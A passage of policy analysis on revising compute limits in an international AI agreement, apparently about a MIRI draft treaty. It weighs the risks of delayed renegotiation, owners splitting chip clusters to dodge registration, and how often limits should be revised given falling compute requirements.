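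A government can also demand something in return for agreeing to a revision. China could refuse to lower a limit until the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports, or the United States could ask for trade concessions. Neither would need to break any rule, and covert projects would benefit from the delay.

Advance notice of a rule change would also give owners time to evade it. If governments announced that the threshold for registering a cluster would fall from 16 chips to 8, some owners might split their clusters before the change. MIRI's draft forbids splitting clusters to avoid registration, but inspectors would have trouble proving that an owner had done this, because clusters of 16 or fewer chips never had to be registered.

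Each time governments renegotiate the rules, they might fail to agree, but renegotiating less often leaves outdated limits in place for longer. If each renegotiation had a 90% chance of success, an agreement renegotiated every year would have a 35% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 73% if it were renegotiated only three times. However, if the computation needed for a dangerous model fell sixfold a year, it would fall 216-fold in three years, and no fixed limit would remain effective. If a research ban slowed progress to a tenth of that rate, the three-year fall would be less than twofold, and negotiators could allow for it from the start. The case for infrequent revision therefore depends on restricting research, which inspectors would find much harder to check than the number of chips in a declared data centre.
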